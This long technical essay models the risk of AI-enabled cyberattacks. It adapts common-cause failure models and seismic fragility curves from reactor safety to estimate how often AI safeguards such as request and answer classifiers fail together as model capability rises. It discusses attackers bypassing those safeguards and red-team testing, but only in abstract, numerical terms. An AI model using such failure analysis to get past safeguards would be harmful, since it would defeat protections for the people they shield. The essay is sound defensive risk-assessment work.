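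Each estimate is also conditional on success at the previous tactic, which gives a second protection against dependence. Murray and colleagues argue that this is as good as conditioning on every earlier success, since failure at any tactic defeats the attack. That argument works if nobody can succeed at one tactic without having succeeded at all the earlier ones. But they also say that the order of the tactics in the product need not match their order in the attack, and that attackers may use a tactic several times. An expert could reasonably take the question to be about the previous tactic alone, and conditioning on that alone gave 0.061 instead of 0.084 in the five-step attack. The difference is smaller once the benchmark score is known, because earlier successes then add less information about the AI.

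Within a tactic, the models go back to treating techniques as independent. Murray and colleagues combine the two probabilities with the standard formula for independent events when either technique would be enough, and multiply them when both are necessary.

### Experts who are unsure

The simulation handles disagreement between experts well because each run picks one expert and uses only that person's estimates, which keeps one expert's high figures together. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.6. Taking one expert at a time gives an average probability of 0.039 for the whole attack. Averaging the two experts' estimates for each step first would give 0.4⁵, or 0.010.

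A single expert's uncertainty is harder to model. Murray and colleagues fit a separate beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each expert's range for each tactic, and they describe no link between one expert's curves. Yet many of an expert's doubts apply to the whole attack. For example, an expert may doubt that an AI that solves Cybench puzzles could cope with a real company's network. If it can't, most of that expert's estimates are too high, and if it copes easily, most are too low.

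Suppose an expert's belief about each of five tactics follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3, which has an average of 0.4 and about 90 per cent of its probability between 0.1 and 0.75. If the program draws a value for each tactic separately, the average probability of a successful attack is 0.010, however wide the expert's ranges are. If it uses one draw for all five tactics, the average is 0.048. The right answer is probably in between, because some doubts concern only one tactic, such as whether the company keeps good backups.

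This is the state-of-knowledge correlation from the reactor studies, except that the unknown is how the benchmark relates to the attack instead of how often a valve fails. The correlation remains even when both benchmark scores are fixed, so it could affect the published figures, unlike the missing dependence between the scores.

The nine models leave out safeguards on the AI itself. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can bypass them, and suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability that they succeed. Unless that probability also depended on the benchmark scores, the extra factor would bring back the independence assumption.

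### A broader network and a method without point probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and colleagues, proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that risk has reached an intolerable level. This probability would replace the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, which a model has either crossed or not. The network would include the AI's capabilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and the conditions of deployment. For instance, an arrow might run from how autonomously a model works to how far an attack can scale.

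They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static to keep up with new evidence. An analyst who learns that a model is more capable than expected can enter this once, and the network updates every variable that depends on it. The analyst can also reason backwards from a harm to its likely causes. In the five-step example, news of one successful attack would raise the probability that the AI is strong from one-half to almost one, and would also raise the estimated chance of success for every other attack with that AI.

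A Bayesian network includes only the dependencies that its builders draw. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, but the two scores at the top are still unlinked. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't calculate the probability of one tactic given success at another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends this kind of backward reasoning.

Each arrow added to a variable multiplies the number of combinations that need probabilities. A variable with five parents, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 3⁵ = 243 combinations, compared with five if its only parent is a capability variable with five levels.

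The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, avoids much of the arithmetic. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), assessors consider an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and the areas of society it could harm. They trace pathways from these to harms and place each risk in a band instead of giving it a single probability. They also use judgement to account for dependence, by considering how aspects of the system interact. An assessor who thinks about each step of a pathway separately can still underestimate the risk of the whole pathway, and a band contains no multiplied probability for others to check. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that analysts could add a Bayesian network to the pathways to represent the dependencies numerically.

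### The case for leaving correlations out

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". They give the example that an AI useful for writing malware is probably also useful for helping the malware escape detection. Murray and Wisakanto are among the co-authors, so the criticism comes partly from people who build these models.

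SaferAI's models assume independence only in how the simulation samples each expert's uncertainty. The steps themselves are dependent, since each estimate is conditional on the previous tactic and a benchmark score.

Experts in SaferAI's Delphi study disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that older models got most of their ability from pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, so models that were good at coding were usually good at negotiating too. Newer models rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success at particular tasks, and this may have weakened the link. This argument is expert opinion rather than measurement, but if it is right, a correlation estimated from older models would be too high for newer ones, at least between technical and social steps.

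Jackson and colleagues also argue against modelling every dependence. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45, so the number of possible correlations soon exceeds what anyone could estimate. Modelling them may require new parameters that are too uncertain to make the model more useful.

This is a good argument against estimating 45 separate correlations, but a weaker one against using a single capability variable, which needs only one slope for each of the ten steps and a distribution for capability. That distribution can still cause the trouble that Jackson and colleagues describe. As the earlier formula showed, the size of the correction depends heavily on the spread of capability, and an analyst may have little basis for choosing that spread.

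Leaving out the spread and multiplying averages amounts to setting the spread to zero, which is one of the few values an analyst has good reason to reject. An analyst who doesn't know the spread can instead calculate the result for several plausible values and report the range, though it may be very wide.

Using fewer steps would also reduce the number of parameters. An expert could estimate, at each capability level, the chance that an attack gets from the first email to the stolen records. That estimate would already include any dependence between the steps it replaces. But it would be harder to check against tests of particular skills, and it wouldn't show where a new safeguard might interrupt the attack.

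Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need several different models, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence in their results. They add that two models may disagree about the annual damage and still rank the possible countermeasures in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Neither kind of agreement is strong evidence if all the models assume independence, because they would then share the same error. That error can affect rankings as well as totals. In the five-step attack, assuming independence doubled the apparent benefit of a sixth obstacle, which could easily rank it above a countermeasure that works better.

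## Beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models

Reactor engineers also had to choose between ignoring dependence and estimating more correlations than their data could support. For common-cause failure, they compromised by summarising all the shared causes in a group of similar components with one or a few numbers, which they estimate from past failures. An AI analyst could do the same for a group of safeguards. However, if a number includes the effect of model capability, it will change whenever the mix of models changes.

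### Splitting the failure probability

The beta-factor model, the simplest of these models, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group at once, and that the rest are independent. If a component's total failure probability is Q, its independent failures have probability (1 − β)Q and the shared failure has probability βQ.

In the fault tree, the analyst replaces each component's basic event with an OR gate over these two events. The shared failure appears under every component in the group, so it is a minimal cut set by itself. For two components that back each other up,

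P(both fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

For the two valves in Jahanian's safety system, a β of 5 per cent raises the probability that both are out of action from 0.000044 to 0.00037. Nearly all of the 0.00037 comes from the βQ term.

Some causes disable only two components in a group of three, which the beta-factor model can't represent. The multiple Greek letter model represents these cases by redefining β as the fraction of a component's failures that at least one other component shares, and adding γ, the fraction of those shared failures that hit all three. It adds more letters for larger groups.

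The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of failed components. Each α is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly that many components, so α₂ is the fraction that disable exactly two. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for reactor analysts, gives formulas for a group of three, where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the probabilities of an event that disables one, two or three particular components:

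| | Beta-factor | Multiple Greek letter | Alpha-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | (1 − β)Q | (1 − β)Q | α₁Q |
| Q₂ | 0 | ½β(1 − γ)Q | ½α₂Q |
| Q₃ | βQ | βγQ | α₃Q |

The ½ is there because a component can share a double failure with either of the other two. If the system works as long as one component does, then

P(all three fail) = Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃.

The NRC works through an example with three emergency diesel generators. Each fails to keep running with probability 0.0268, and the factors are α₁ = 0.986, α₂ = 0.0110 and α₃ = 0.00348. These values give Q₁ = 0.0264, Q₂ = 0.000147 and Q₃ = 0.0000932, and the chance of losing all three generators is 0.000123. Treating the generators as independent would give 0.000019, less than a sixth of that. Three-quarters of the 0.000123 comes from Q₃, the probability that a shared cause disables all three at once.

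The multiple Greek letter model gives the same answer with β = 0.0145 and γ = 0.24. The beta-factor model with the same β gives 0.00041, more than three times too high, because it treats every double failure as a triple one.

The alpha-factor formulas in the table assume that engineers test the components at staggered times. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) also gives formulas for components tested together, which produce a Q₃ nearly three times as large for the same α₃. An analyst who borrows a factor therefore has to know how engineers ran the tests behind it.

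### Where the factors come from

American plant operators report equipment failures to an industry database, and staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports to decide which ones share a cause. They then estimate α₂ mostly by dividing the number of double failures by the number of all failures. The laboratory combines these counts with a starting estimate from a broader set of equipment, because most types of component have very few shared failures on record.

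Fewer common-cause events are being recorded. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count about 33 a year across American reactors in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020. Events that disabled a whole group of components fell from five a year to one every two years.

Engineers without such records often use a checklist. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, design diversity and staff training. The score gives a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for logic solvers, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

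All three models assume that the components in a group are alike. The formulas contain a single Q and give every pair in the group the same chance of failing together. Analysts also tend to group similar components because they need to pool sparse records. The NRC therefore advises against putting two kinds of diesel generator in one group if they need different failure rates. It concedes that this leaves out causes the two kinds still share, such as the same maintenance practices.

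Shared causes sometimes affect different kinds of equipment. In 1998, faulty packing at the Sequoyah plant disabled both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which are meant to back each other up partly because they work differently. The NRC recommends treating such cases as an uncertainty rather than modelling them explicitly, because the data are too limited.

The misuse tree has this problem throughout. Its three events have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so there is no single Q. They also differ in kind, since two are things the attacker does and one is a classifier's mistake. If a tenth of the classifier's failures came from a cause shared with the other two events, that cause would account for a twentieth of the successful break-ins and a thirtieth of the successful thefts of records, so a single β can't describe all three. Two similar safeguards, such as a classifier that screens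 requests and another that screens answers, come closer to what the models assume.

### The β that capability implies

Suppose an attacker has to get past two such safeguards. Each fails with probability 0.001 against a weak model and 0.1 against a strong one, and once the model is known they fail independently. An analyst who looks only at the averages will still find that the two fail together more often than independence predicts, and can choose a β to account for the excess. To find it, the analyst sets the beta-factor formula for two components equal to the true probability that both fail:

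((1 − β)Q)² + βQ = E[p(θ)²], where Q = E[p(θ)].

If the models are equally likely, Q is 0.0505 and both safeguards fail with probability 0.0050, so β is about 0.054. The table shows results for other mixes.

| Chance that the model is strong | Each safeguard fails | Both fail | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.00010 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.0109 | 0.0010 | 0.083 |
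| 50% | 0.0505 | 0.0050 | 0.054 |
| 90% | 0.0901 | 0.0090 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0 |

As the share of attempts involving the strong model grows, β rises, peaks at a share of about a tenth, and then falls back to zero. The probability that both safeguards fail rises throughout the table, so a falling β does not indicate that the safeguards are getting safer.

If the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of having the strong model, that model accounts for 92 per cent of each safeguard's failures. A failure of the first safeguard is then good evidence that the attacker has the strong model, and the probability that the second fails rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent, the analyst already expected the strong model, so the first failure barely changes the probability that the second will fail. When failures are rare, β is roughly the variance of p(θ) divided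 by its average. β therefore depends on how capability is distributed and how strongly it affects each safeguard's failure probability, and a new generation of models can change both.

Suppose an analyst estimates a β of 0.054 from the equal mix. The weak model is then replaced by one that beats each safeguard half the time, so attackers are equally likely to have a model whose chance is 0.1 or 0.5. The correct β is now 0.28. If the analyst updates the average failure probability to 0.3 but keeps the old β, the estimated chance that both safeguards fail is 0.097, when it should be 0.13. An outdated β can also make the estimate too high. A β of 0.083, correct when a tenth of attempts involve the strong model, gives a result almost 60 per cent too high when nine-tenths of attempts involve it.

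Testing can also mislead the analyst. A red team (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) that uses only one model will find that the safeguards fail independently and report a β of zero, which is wrong for a mix of models.

The beta-factor model also misrepresents the effect of capability. It assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard at once, as contaminated fuel may stop every generator in a reactor, but a strong model only raises each safeguard's chance of failing to 0.1. With a third identical safeguard and an equal mix of models, the probability that all three fail is 0.0005, but the beta-factor model gives 0.0028. Fitting the multiple Greek letter model to the same three safeguards gives a γ below 0.01, compared with 0.24 for the diesel generators. The fit is good, but each further safeguard would need another parameter, and every parameter would change with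 the mix of models.

### Counting capability twice

NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to common-cause failure, recommends that analysts explicitly model the shared causes they know about and use the parametric factors (β, γ and the α's) only for the rest. Rausand likewise gives causes such as a power failure, a lightning strike or a calibration error their own events in the tree, and uses a single combined event for the remaining shared causes, which would be unmanageable to model one by one.

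The NRC gives the example of several relief valves that share one power supply. If the fault tree doesn't include the supply, the valves' common-cause factor may account for its failures. But an analyst who wants to know what a fault in the supply would do has to add it to the tree as a separate event, and the common-cause factor should then exclude failures of the supply.

Capability is a known shared cause, so by this rule it belongs in the tree, with a probability p(θ) for each event it affects. Any additional β should cover only the dependence that remains at a fixed capability level, for example because both classifiers were trained on the same flawed data.

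A β estimated from records that mix several models already includes the effect of capability, so an analyst who applies it within a separate calculation for each model counts that effect twice. In the equal mix, using the β of 0.054 this way gives a 0.0072 chance that both safeguards fail, instead of 0.0050. For the weak model alone, the calculated chance is about 55 times too high. The analyst can avoid this by estimating the residual β from attempts made with one model at a time.

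Reactor analysts have made a similar mistake. The NRC found that in some plant models, analysts had placed the same diesel generator in several overlapping groups to avoid underestimating common-cause failure, and that this could lead them to overestimate it.

### Tying the factors to causes

An ordinary α averages over every cause in the records, which is a problem when analysts assess an incident whose cause they know. Critics in the industry ask why the calculation for a generator that failed because of a design error should include failures caused by flooding.

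O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, proposed breaking the factors down. Their partial alpha-factor model splits each α by coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to the same cause, such as a shared design or maintenance crew. The ordinary factor becomes a weighted sum,

αₖ = w₁αₖ,₁ + w₂αₖ,₂ + …,

where each weight w is the share of failures that could have spread through that coupling factor. In 2021 Ma and colleagues compared this with a Bayesian network of causes and coupling factors. They preferred the partial alpha-factor model after weighing the available data, the software needed and ease of use.

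The causal alpha-factor model, which grew out of this work, instead splits the factors by cause of failure into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. The factors can differ greatly between groups. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues gives an ordinary α₂ of 0.0107, but 0.0152 for design causes and 0.0347 for environmental ones.

*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) found serious problems with the data behind these figures. The database allows one cause per failure, but many failures have several. In one example, a pump failed because humidity from a steam leak reached its controls through a cabinet that maintenance staff hadn't sealed properly. An analyst could reasonably call this an environmental failure or a human one.

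Splitting scarce data into five groups also leaves very little in each. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, which Wishart and colleagues consider too uncertain to use, and 5 per cent have one above 10,000.

The NRC generally recommends against using causal factors to assess incidents, partly because the factors come from past failures. A flaw that would disable a whole group but has rarely occurred can therefore look harmless in the data. An analyst who sorted past AI safeguard failures by the model involved would have the same problem with the newest model, because it would have the fewest failures on record.

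The review's most useful finding for an AI analyst concerns extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's water intake, which has an α₂ of 0.219, about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues argue that these events shouldn't contribute to a common-cause factor because they aren't random. The storm or debris that challenges the plant also stresses its components, so analysts should model the component failures as consequences of that event, as they already do for earthquakes. Capability resembles this kind of stress more than a manufacturing defect, because it acts on every safeguard at once, its strength varies, and an analyst can often estimate that strength.

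### When a rough β is better than none

An analyst may know the average failure rate of each of two safeguards but not how either responds to capability. For reactors, the NRC says the beta-factor model may be useful when information is limited. About 10 per cent of 341 recorded common-cause events involved similar components in more than one reactor on a site, so the NRC tells analysts to multiply the ordinary factors by a rough value of 0.1 for such cases until better estimates exist. It also recommends that they repeat the calculation with other values.

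A rough β would considerably improve the estimate for two similar safeguards. When a tenth of attempts involve the strong model, the true chance that both fail is 0.0010, but assuming independence gives 0.00012. Values of β from 0.01 to 0.10, the range the IEC checklist gives for sensors, produce estimates between 0.0002 and 0.0012, all closer to the true value than the estimate that assumes independence.

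The case is much weaker for a long attack path, because βQ doesn't shrink as the path gets longer. In the five-step attack, where each step succeeds with probability 0.1 or 0.7, a β of 0.10 gives 0.046, which is closer to the true 0.084 than the 0.010 obtained by assuming independence. But for ten steps it gives 0.040, almost three times the true 0.014. The beta-factor model also understates the benefit of extra defences. With this β, adding a sixth step to the five-step attack appears to reduce the risk by only 8 per cent, when the true reduction is 30 per cent. Assuming independence exaggerates the benefit, so either method would mislead an analyst comparing safeguards.

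Rausand points out another problem with using β to judge improvements. The formula holds Q constant, so lowering β raises the probability of independent failures. Suppose a developer retrains one classifier on new data so that it no longer shares the other's blind spots. If the analyst records this only as a lower β, the calculation implies that each classifier has gained new blind spots of its own to replace the shared ones. To avoid this, the analyst has to lower Q as well.

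A rough β is therefore reasonable for two or three similar safeguards, if the analyst tries a wide range of values and estimates it again when the models change. But modelling capability directly needs only one more number. The beta-factor model needs Q and β, while the two-level calculation needs how often the safeguards fail against a weak model, how often they fail against a strong one, and what share of attempts involve the strong one. Those three are probably easier to guess than Q and β, and the analyst can replace each guess with a measurement when one becomes available.

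## Seismic fragility curves as a template

Reactor analysts keep earthquakes outside the fault tree instead of representing their damage with a common-cause factor. They estimate how likely each component is to fail at each strength of shaking, then solve the tree once for each strength. An AI analyst could treat capability the same way, with safeguards in place of tanks and pumps.

### From earthquakes to failures per year

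Seismologists first produce a hazard curve, H(a), for the site. It gives the number of earthquakes per year in which the peak acceleration of the ground exceeds a. The unit is g, the acceleration due to gravity. Structural engineers then give each component a fragility curve, which is the probability that it fails as a function of a. Systems analysts put these probabilities into the fault tree and solve it at each acceleration. Finally they weight each answer by how often earthquakes of that size happen and add up the results:

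failures per year = ∫ P(top event | a) × |dH(a)/da| da.

The table below does this for two identical water tanks that back each other up, using only three sizes of earthquake. The earthquake frequencies are invented.

| Peak acceleration | Earthquakes per million years | One given tank fails | Both tanks fail | Double failures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 g | 50 | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
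| 0.7 g | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 g | 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.946 | 0.47 |
| All | 54.5 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 1.51 |

At each acceleration, the probability that both tanks fail is the square of the probability that a given tank fails. Squaring the overall average of 0.071 instead would give 0.27 double failures per million years, less than a fifth of the correct rate.

When seismic analysts call two components independent, they mean independent at a given ground acceleration. Even their most optimistic calculation therefore includes the main shared cause of failure, whereas the ordinary fault tree calculation for AI misuse leaves out model capability.

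### Two uncertainties in one curve

Engineers usually assume that a component's capacity, the acceleration at which it fails, follows a lognormal distribution. The fragility curve is then

p(a) = Φ(ln(a/Aₘ)/β),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Aₘ is the median capacity, the acceleration at which the component fails half the time. A small β makes the curve rise steeply around Aₘ, and a large β makes it rise gradually.

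Two kinds of uncertainty contribute to β. The first, β_R, is randomness, because two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a tank differently. The second, β_U, is engineers' incomplete knowledge of the tank's median capacity. Further study of the tank can reduce β_U but not β_R. To show the two separately, analysts draw a family of curves, each with a different possible median and a spread of β_R. The average of the family is a single curve with β = √(β_R² + β_U²).

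Engineers often summarise the family with the high-confidence-low-probability-of-failure value, or HCLPF. This is the acceleration at which they are 95 per cent confident that the component's chance of failing is below 5 per cent:

HCLPF = Aₘ × exp(−1.645(β_R + β_U)).

For a tank with a median capacity of 0.7 g, β_R of 0.20 and β_U of 0.30, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true median is at least 0.43 g. A tank with a median of 0.43 g has a 5 per cent chance of failing at 0.31 g, so the HCLPF is 0.31 g.

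### Two tanks and the Reed–McCann method

In *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (NUREG/CR-7237), a report for the NRC, Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) calculated how often two such tanks would fail together. They used the hazard curve from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia.

| Assumption about the tanks at a given acceleration | Joint failures per million years |
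|---|---|
| Independent | 1.61 |
| Partly dependent (Reed–McCann method) | 1.90 |
| Fully dependent | 3.77 |

Most seismic studies assume that identical components standing next to each other all fail together and that all other components fail independently. The Reed–McCann method, from 1985, allows for partial dependence by separating the uncertainty that two components share from the uncertainty that belongs to each alone.

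The tanks share some uncertainty because they have the same design and materials and stand on the same ground. Budnitz and colleagues put the shared part at 0.15 for both β_R and β_U. Variances add, so the part of β_U specific to each tank is √(0.30² − 0.15²) = 0.26, and the corresponding part of β_R is √(0.20² − 0.15²) = 0.13.

The method then has two stages. The first deals with lack of knowledge. The program draws a separate median for each tank and multiplies both by one shared random factor. In the first draw of the example, the medians were 0.83 g and 0.64 g and the shared factor was 1.30, which gave 1.08 g and 0.83 g. The second stage deals with randomness. For each pair of medians, the program calculates

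P(both fail | a) = ∫ P(A fails | a, x) × P(B fails | a, x) × f(x) dx,

where x is the shared random part of the tanks' capacities and f(x) is its distribution. This is the same calculation as for a shared capability parent, applied to whatever the tanks still have in common once the acceleration is known. The program averages the resulting curves and integrates the average over the hazard curve.

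The result is only 18 per cent above the figure for independent tanks, partly because the shared parts make up about 35 per cent of the variance in each tank's log capacity, a share set by judgement. When Budnitz and colleagues raised the shared part of β_U to 0.25, the result rose to 2.88 per million years. When they also raised the shared part of β_R to 0.18, it fell to 2.36, even though tanks with more in common should fail together more often.

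This is probably because they drew only ten pairs of medians. In an example with three components, they found that one unusual draw in ten could noticeably shift the average. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, recalculated the two-tank example with between 10 and 200 draws and found that the curve stabilized at about 30 draws.

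Budnitz and colleagues also asked six experts how likely a second tank is to fail if the first has. For accelerations between the HCLPF and the median, most said 0.1 to 0.3, but one said it might be as high as 0.5 to 0.7. Builders assemble the tanks on site, so two supposedly identical tanks differ in small ways that affect their strength. For motor control centres, which are electrical cabinets, the experts agreed on about 0.7 near the HCLPF and 0.9 near the median.

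Dependence between components at a given acceleration usually has a moderate effect on the total risk. In ten plant studies that Budnitz and colleagues reviewed, different assumptions about this dependence typically changed the estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes by 30 to 60 per cent, and always by less than a factor of two. The estimated frequencies of some individual accident sequences changed by a factor of two to four.

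### When backups stop helping

A backup helps less as the shaking gets stronger. Budnitz and colleagues show this for components with a median capacity of 1.27 g and a β of 0.4 that fail independently at each acceleration:

| Peak acceleration | One fails | Two of two fail | Three of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 g | 0.157 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 1.25 g | 0.484 | 0.234 | 0.113 |
| 2.50 g | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.870 |

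Two backups make total failure about 40 times less likely at 0.85 g, but reduce its probability by less than a tenth at 2.50 g. After integrating over one site's hazard curve, Budnitz and colleagues found that the first backup cut the frequency of total failure by a factor of 3.4, and the second by only a further factor of 1.8. Most of the remaining risk came from earthquakes strong enough to overwhelm every copy.

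Assuming full dependence is cautious when several components must all fail, but it understates the risk when one failure is enough. Analysts often represent a group of components by its weakest member and assume that the rest fail with it. Korlapati and colleagues tested this on two motor control centres on different floors, where the pair fails if either one does. The weaker one has a median capacity of 1.22 g, but with partial dependence the pair has a median of 1.13 g, because sometimes the stronger one fails first. For the supports of a steam generator, the median fell from 1.35 g to 1.23 g. The effect is largest when the components are about equally strong, and it shrinks as one becomes much weaker than the others.

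An analyst of AI harm could make the same mistake by counting only the easiest of several ways attackers can get around a safeguard. This understates the risk, especially if the other ways are nearly as easy.

### The same calculation for safeguards

The parts of a seismic study correspond to parts of an AI misuse tree as follows:

| Seismic study | AI misuse tree |
|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration, a | Capability level, θ |
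| Hazard curve | Attempts per year at or above each capability level |
| Median capacity, Aₘ | Capability level at which a safeguard fails half the time |
| Randomness, β_R | Differences between attempts at the same capability level, such as how the attacker words a request |
| Lack of knowledge, β_U | Doubt about how strong the safeguard is |

Suppose an attacker must get past two safeguards, and each fails with probability Φ(θ − 2). This is the fragility formula with ln a replaced by θ, the median set to 2 and β set to 1. Suppose also that θ follows a standard normal distribution across attempts, and that the safeguards fail independently once θ is known.

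A safeguard fails when θ exceeds its capacity, which is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The difference between θ and the capacity has mean −2 and variance 2, so the average probability of failure is Φ(−2/√2), or 0.079. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.006. The correct calculation multiplies at each θ first:

P(both fail) = ∫ Φ(θ − 2)² φ(θ) dθ ≈ 0.023,

where φ is the standard normal density. The true probability is nearly four times the product of the averages. At 50 attempts a year, that means slightly more than one double failure a year instead of one every three years. About nine-tenths of the double failures come from attempts with θ above 1, which make up only 16 per cent of all attempts.

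The two safeguards might also share weaknesses. If they had 35 per cent of their variance in common, as the tanks do, the probability that both fail would rise from 0.023 to about 0.033. If their capacities were always identical, that probability would be 0.079, the same as for one safeguard.

Unlike a β-factor, the fragility curves don't have to be re-estimated when models improve. If average capability rises by one unit and the safeguards stay the same, the analyst replaces only the distribution of θ, and the probability of a double failure rises from 0.023 to 0.113.

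An HCLPF would also be a useful measure of a safeguard's strength. If the β of 1 in the example combines a β_R of 0.8 and a β_U of 0.6, the HCLPF is 2 − 1.645 × 1.4, or −0.3. The best estimate is that the safeguard stops almost 98 per cent of attempts when capability is average. But the developer can be 95 per cent confident of stopping 95 per cent of attempts only when capability is somewhat below average.

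### Where the analogy fails

Acceleration has a physical unit, so seismologists and structural engineers can work separately and still combine their curves. Capability has no agreed unit, although psychometrics offers ways to build a scale from test results. The unit can be arbitrary, since doubling every θ in both curves would leave the integral unchanged, but both curves must use the same scale. An analyst can't combine a safeguard's curve from one laboratory's benchmark with a distribution of capability from another's without a way to put both benchmarks on one scale.

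Acceleration doesn't describe an earthquake completely. Budnitz and colleagues cite a study of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which concluded that components with different natural frequencies of vibration respond almost independently, even on the same floor. Components with the same frequency generally respond alike, even in different buildings. A single θ for capability is probably incomplete in a similar way. Two safeguards that depend on the same skill, such as writing persuasive text, may fail together more often than θ would predict, and two that depend on different skills less often.

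A more serious difference is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, choose their targets. In a seismic study, uncertainty about the hazard is independent of uncertainty about the components. But strengthening an AI safeguard may lead some attackers to give up and others to switch to a more capable or less protected model. The distribution of θ then depends on the fragility curves, and an analyst who changes one while holding the other fixed will get the wrong answer.

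Attackers who can choose among services also get several chances. In the example, a safeguard fails 16 per cent of the time at θ = 1. If an attacker can try two services at θ = 1 and their safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 29 per cent. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt would do better still.

Better models may also improve the safeguards, whereas earthquakes don't strengthen buildings. A fragility curve rises with acceleration, but if better models do improve a safeguard, its probability of failure won't necessarily rise with θ.

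An engineer can usually treat a site's earthquake hazard as steady over the life of a plant and estimate it from a long geological record. The models that attackers use have been getting more capable, so a hazard curve for AI soon goes out of date. As capability rises, more attempts also fall in the range where backups do little good.

These differences mostly concern the hazard curve. The calculation is still valid for AI, but an analyst will find it harder to estimate how often attackers will use each capability level.

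### Measuring a safeguard's curve

To measure a safeguard's fragility curve, a laboratory would need to define failure precisely and run attempts with models at several known levels of capability. Some should be capable enough to beat the safeguard most of the time. The laboratory would have to measure each model's θ with the safeguard switched off, so that it doesn't mistake refusals for low capability.

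Reactor engineers have run many shaking-table tests, but Budnitz and colleagues found the results largely useless for estimating dependence. Most tests only check that an item still works at the required level of shaking. The few that continue until something breaks usually involve one item. Budnitz and colleagues say the ideal test would shake two identical items side by side until they fail, but a full programme of such tests would be very expensive.

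AI developers could leave the same gap in their data. A developer that stops testing a classifier once it meets its target learns little about the rest of the curve. Testing each safeguard with the others switched off shows how often each fails, but not how often they fail together.

Repeating a test on a classifier is much cheaper than breaking a pump, but double failures can still be hard to observe. In the example, both safeguards fail together about once in 1,900 attempts at θ = 0, so a laboratory would need nearly 40,000 attempts to see 20 double failures. It would need about 800 at θ = 1 and 80 at θ = 2. The attempts must also differ, since thousands of copies of one request would test only that request.

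Testing only at high capability would be quick but would miss the range where dependence matters most. Experts at a workshop held by Budnitz and colleagues put that range at failure probabilities between about 5 per cent and 25 to 35 per cent. Failures below this range tend to come from flaws specific to one item, and above it both items are likely to fail anyway. For the two safeguards in the example, the range corresponds to θ between roughly 0.4 and 1.5.

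Errors in the measured fragility curve carry over into the failure rate calculated from it. Iervolino (2017) makes this point about buildings, whose fragility curves engineers often derive from a limited sample of simulated earthquakes. The failure rate is therefore only an estimate, even if the hazard curve is exactly right.

The laboratory also can't measure the curve above the capability levels its testers can reach. If they could reach only θ = 1 in the example, the measured part of the curve would account for about a tenth of the double failures, and the estimate of the rest would depend on the curve's assumed shape. This could easily happen if attackers had better tools than the testers, or if the estimate had to cover models that don't exist yet.

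## From measured ability to the probability of a step: item response theory

A safeguard's fragility curve requires a scale of capability, as does p(θ) for every other event in the tree. Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different papers but must be marked on one scale. To solve it, they developed item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. It also gives the probability that a student of a given ability answers a given question correctly. If we treat AI models as the students and attack steps as the questions, this probability is p(θ).

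### Inferring ability from passes and failures

The simplest version is the Rasch model. For an agent (an AI model with its tools and prompts) attempting a task,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher it passes 73 per cent of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27 per cent. The unit is called a logit, because θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of passing.

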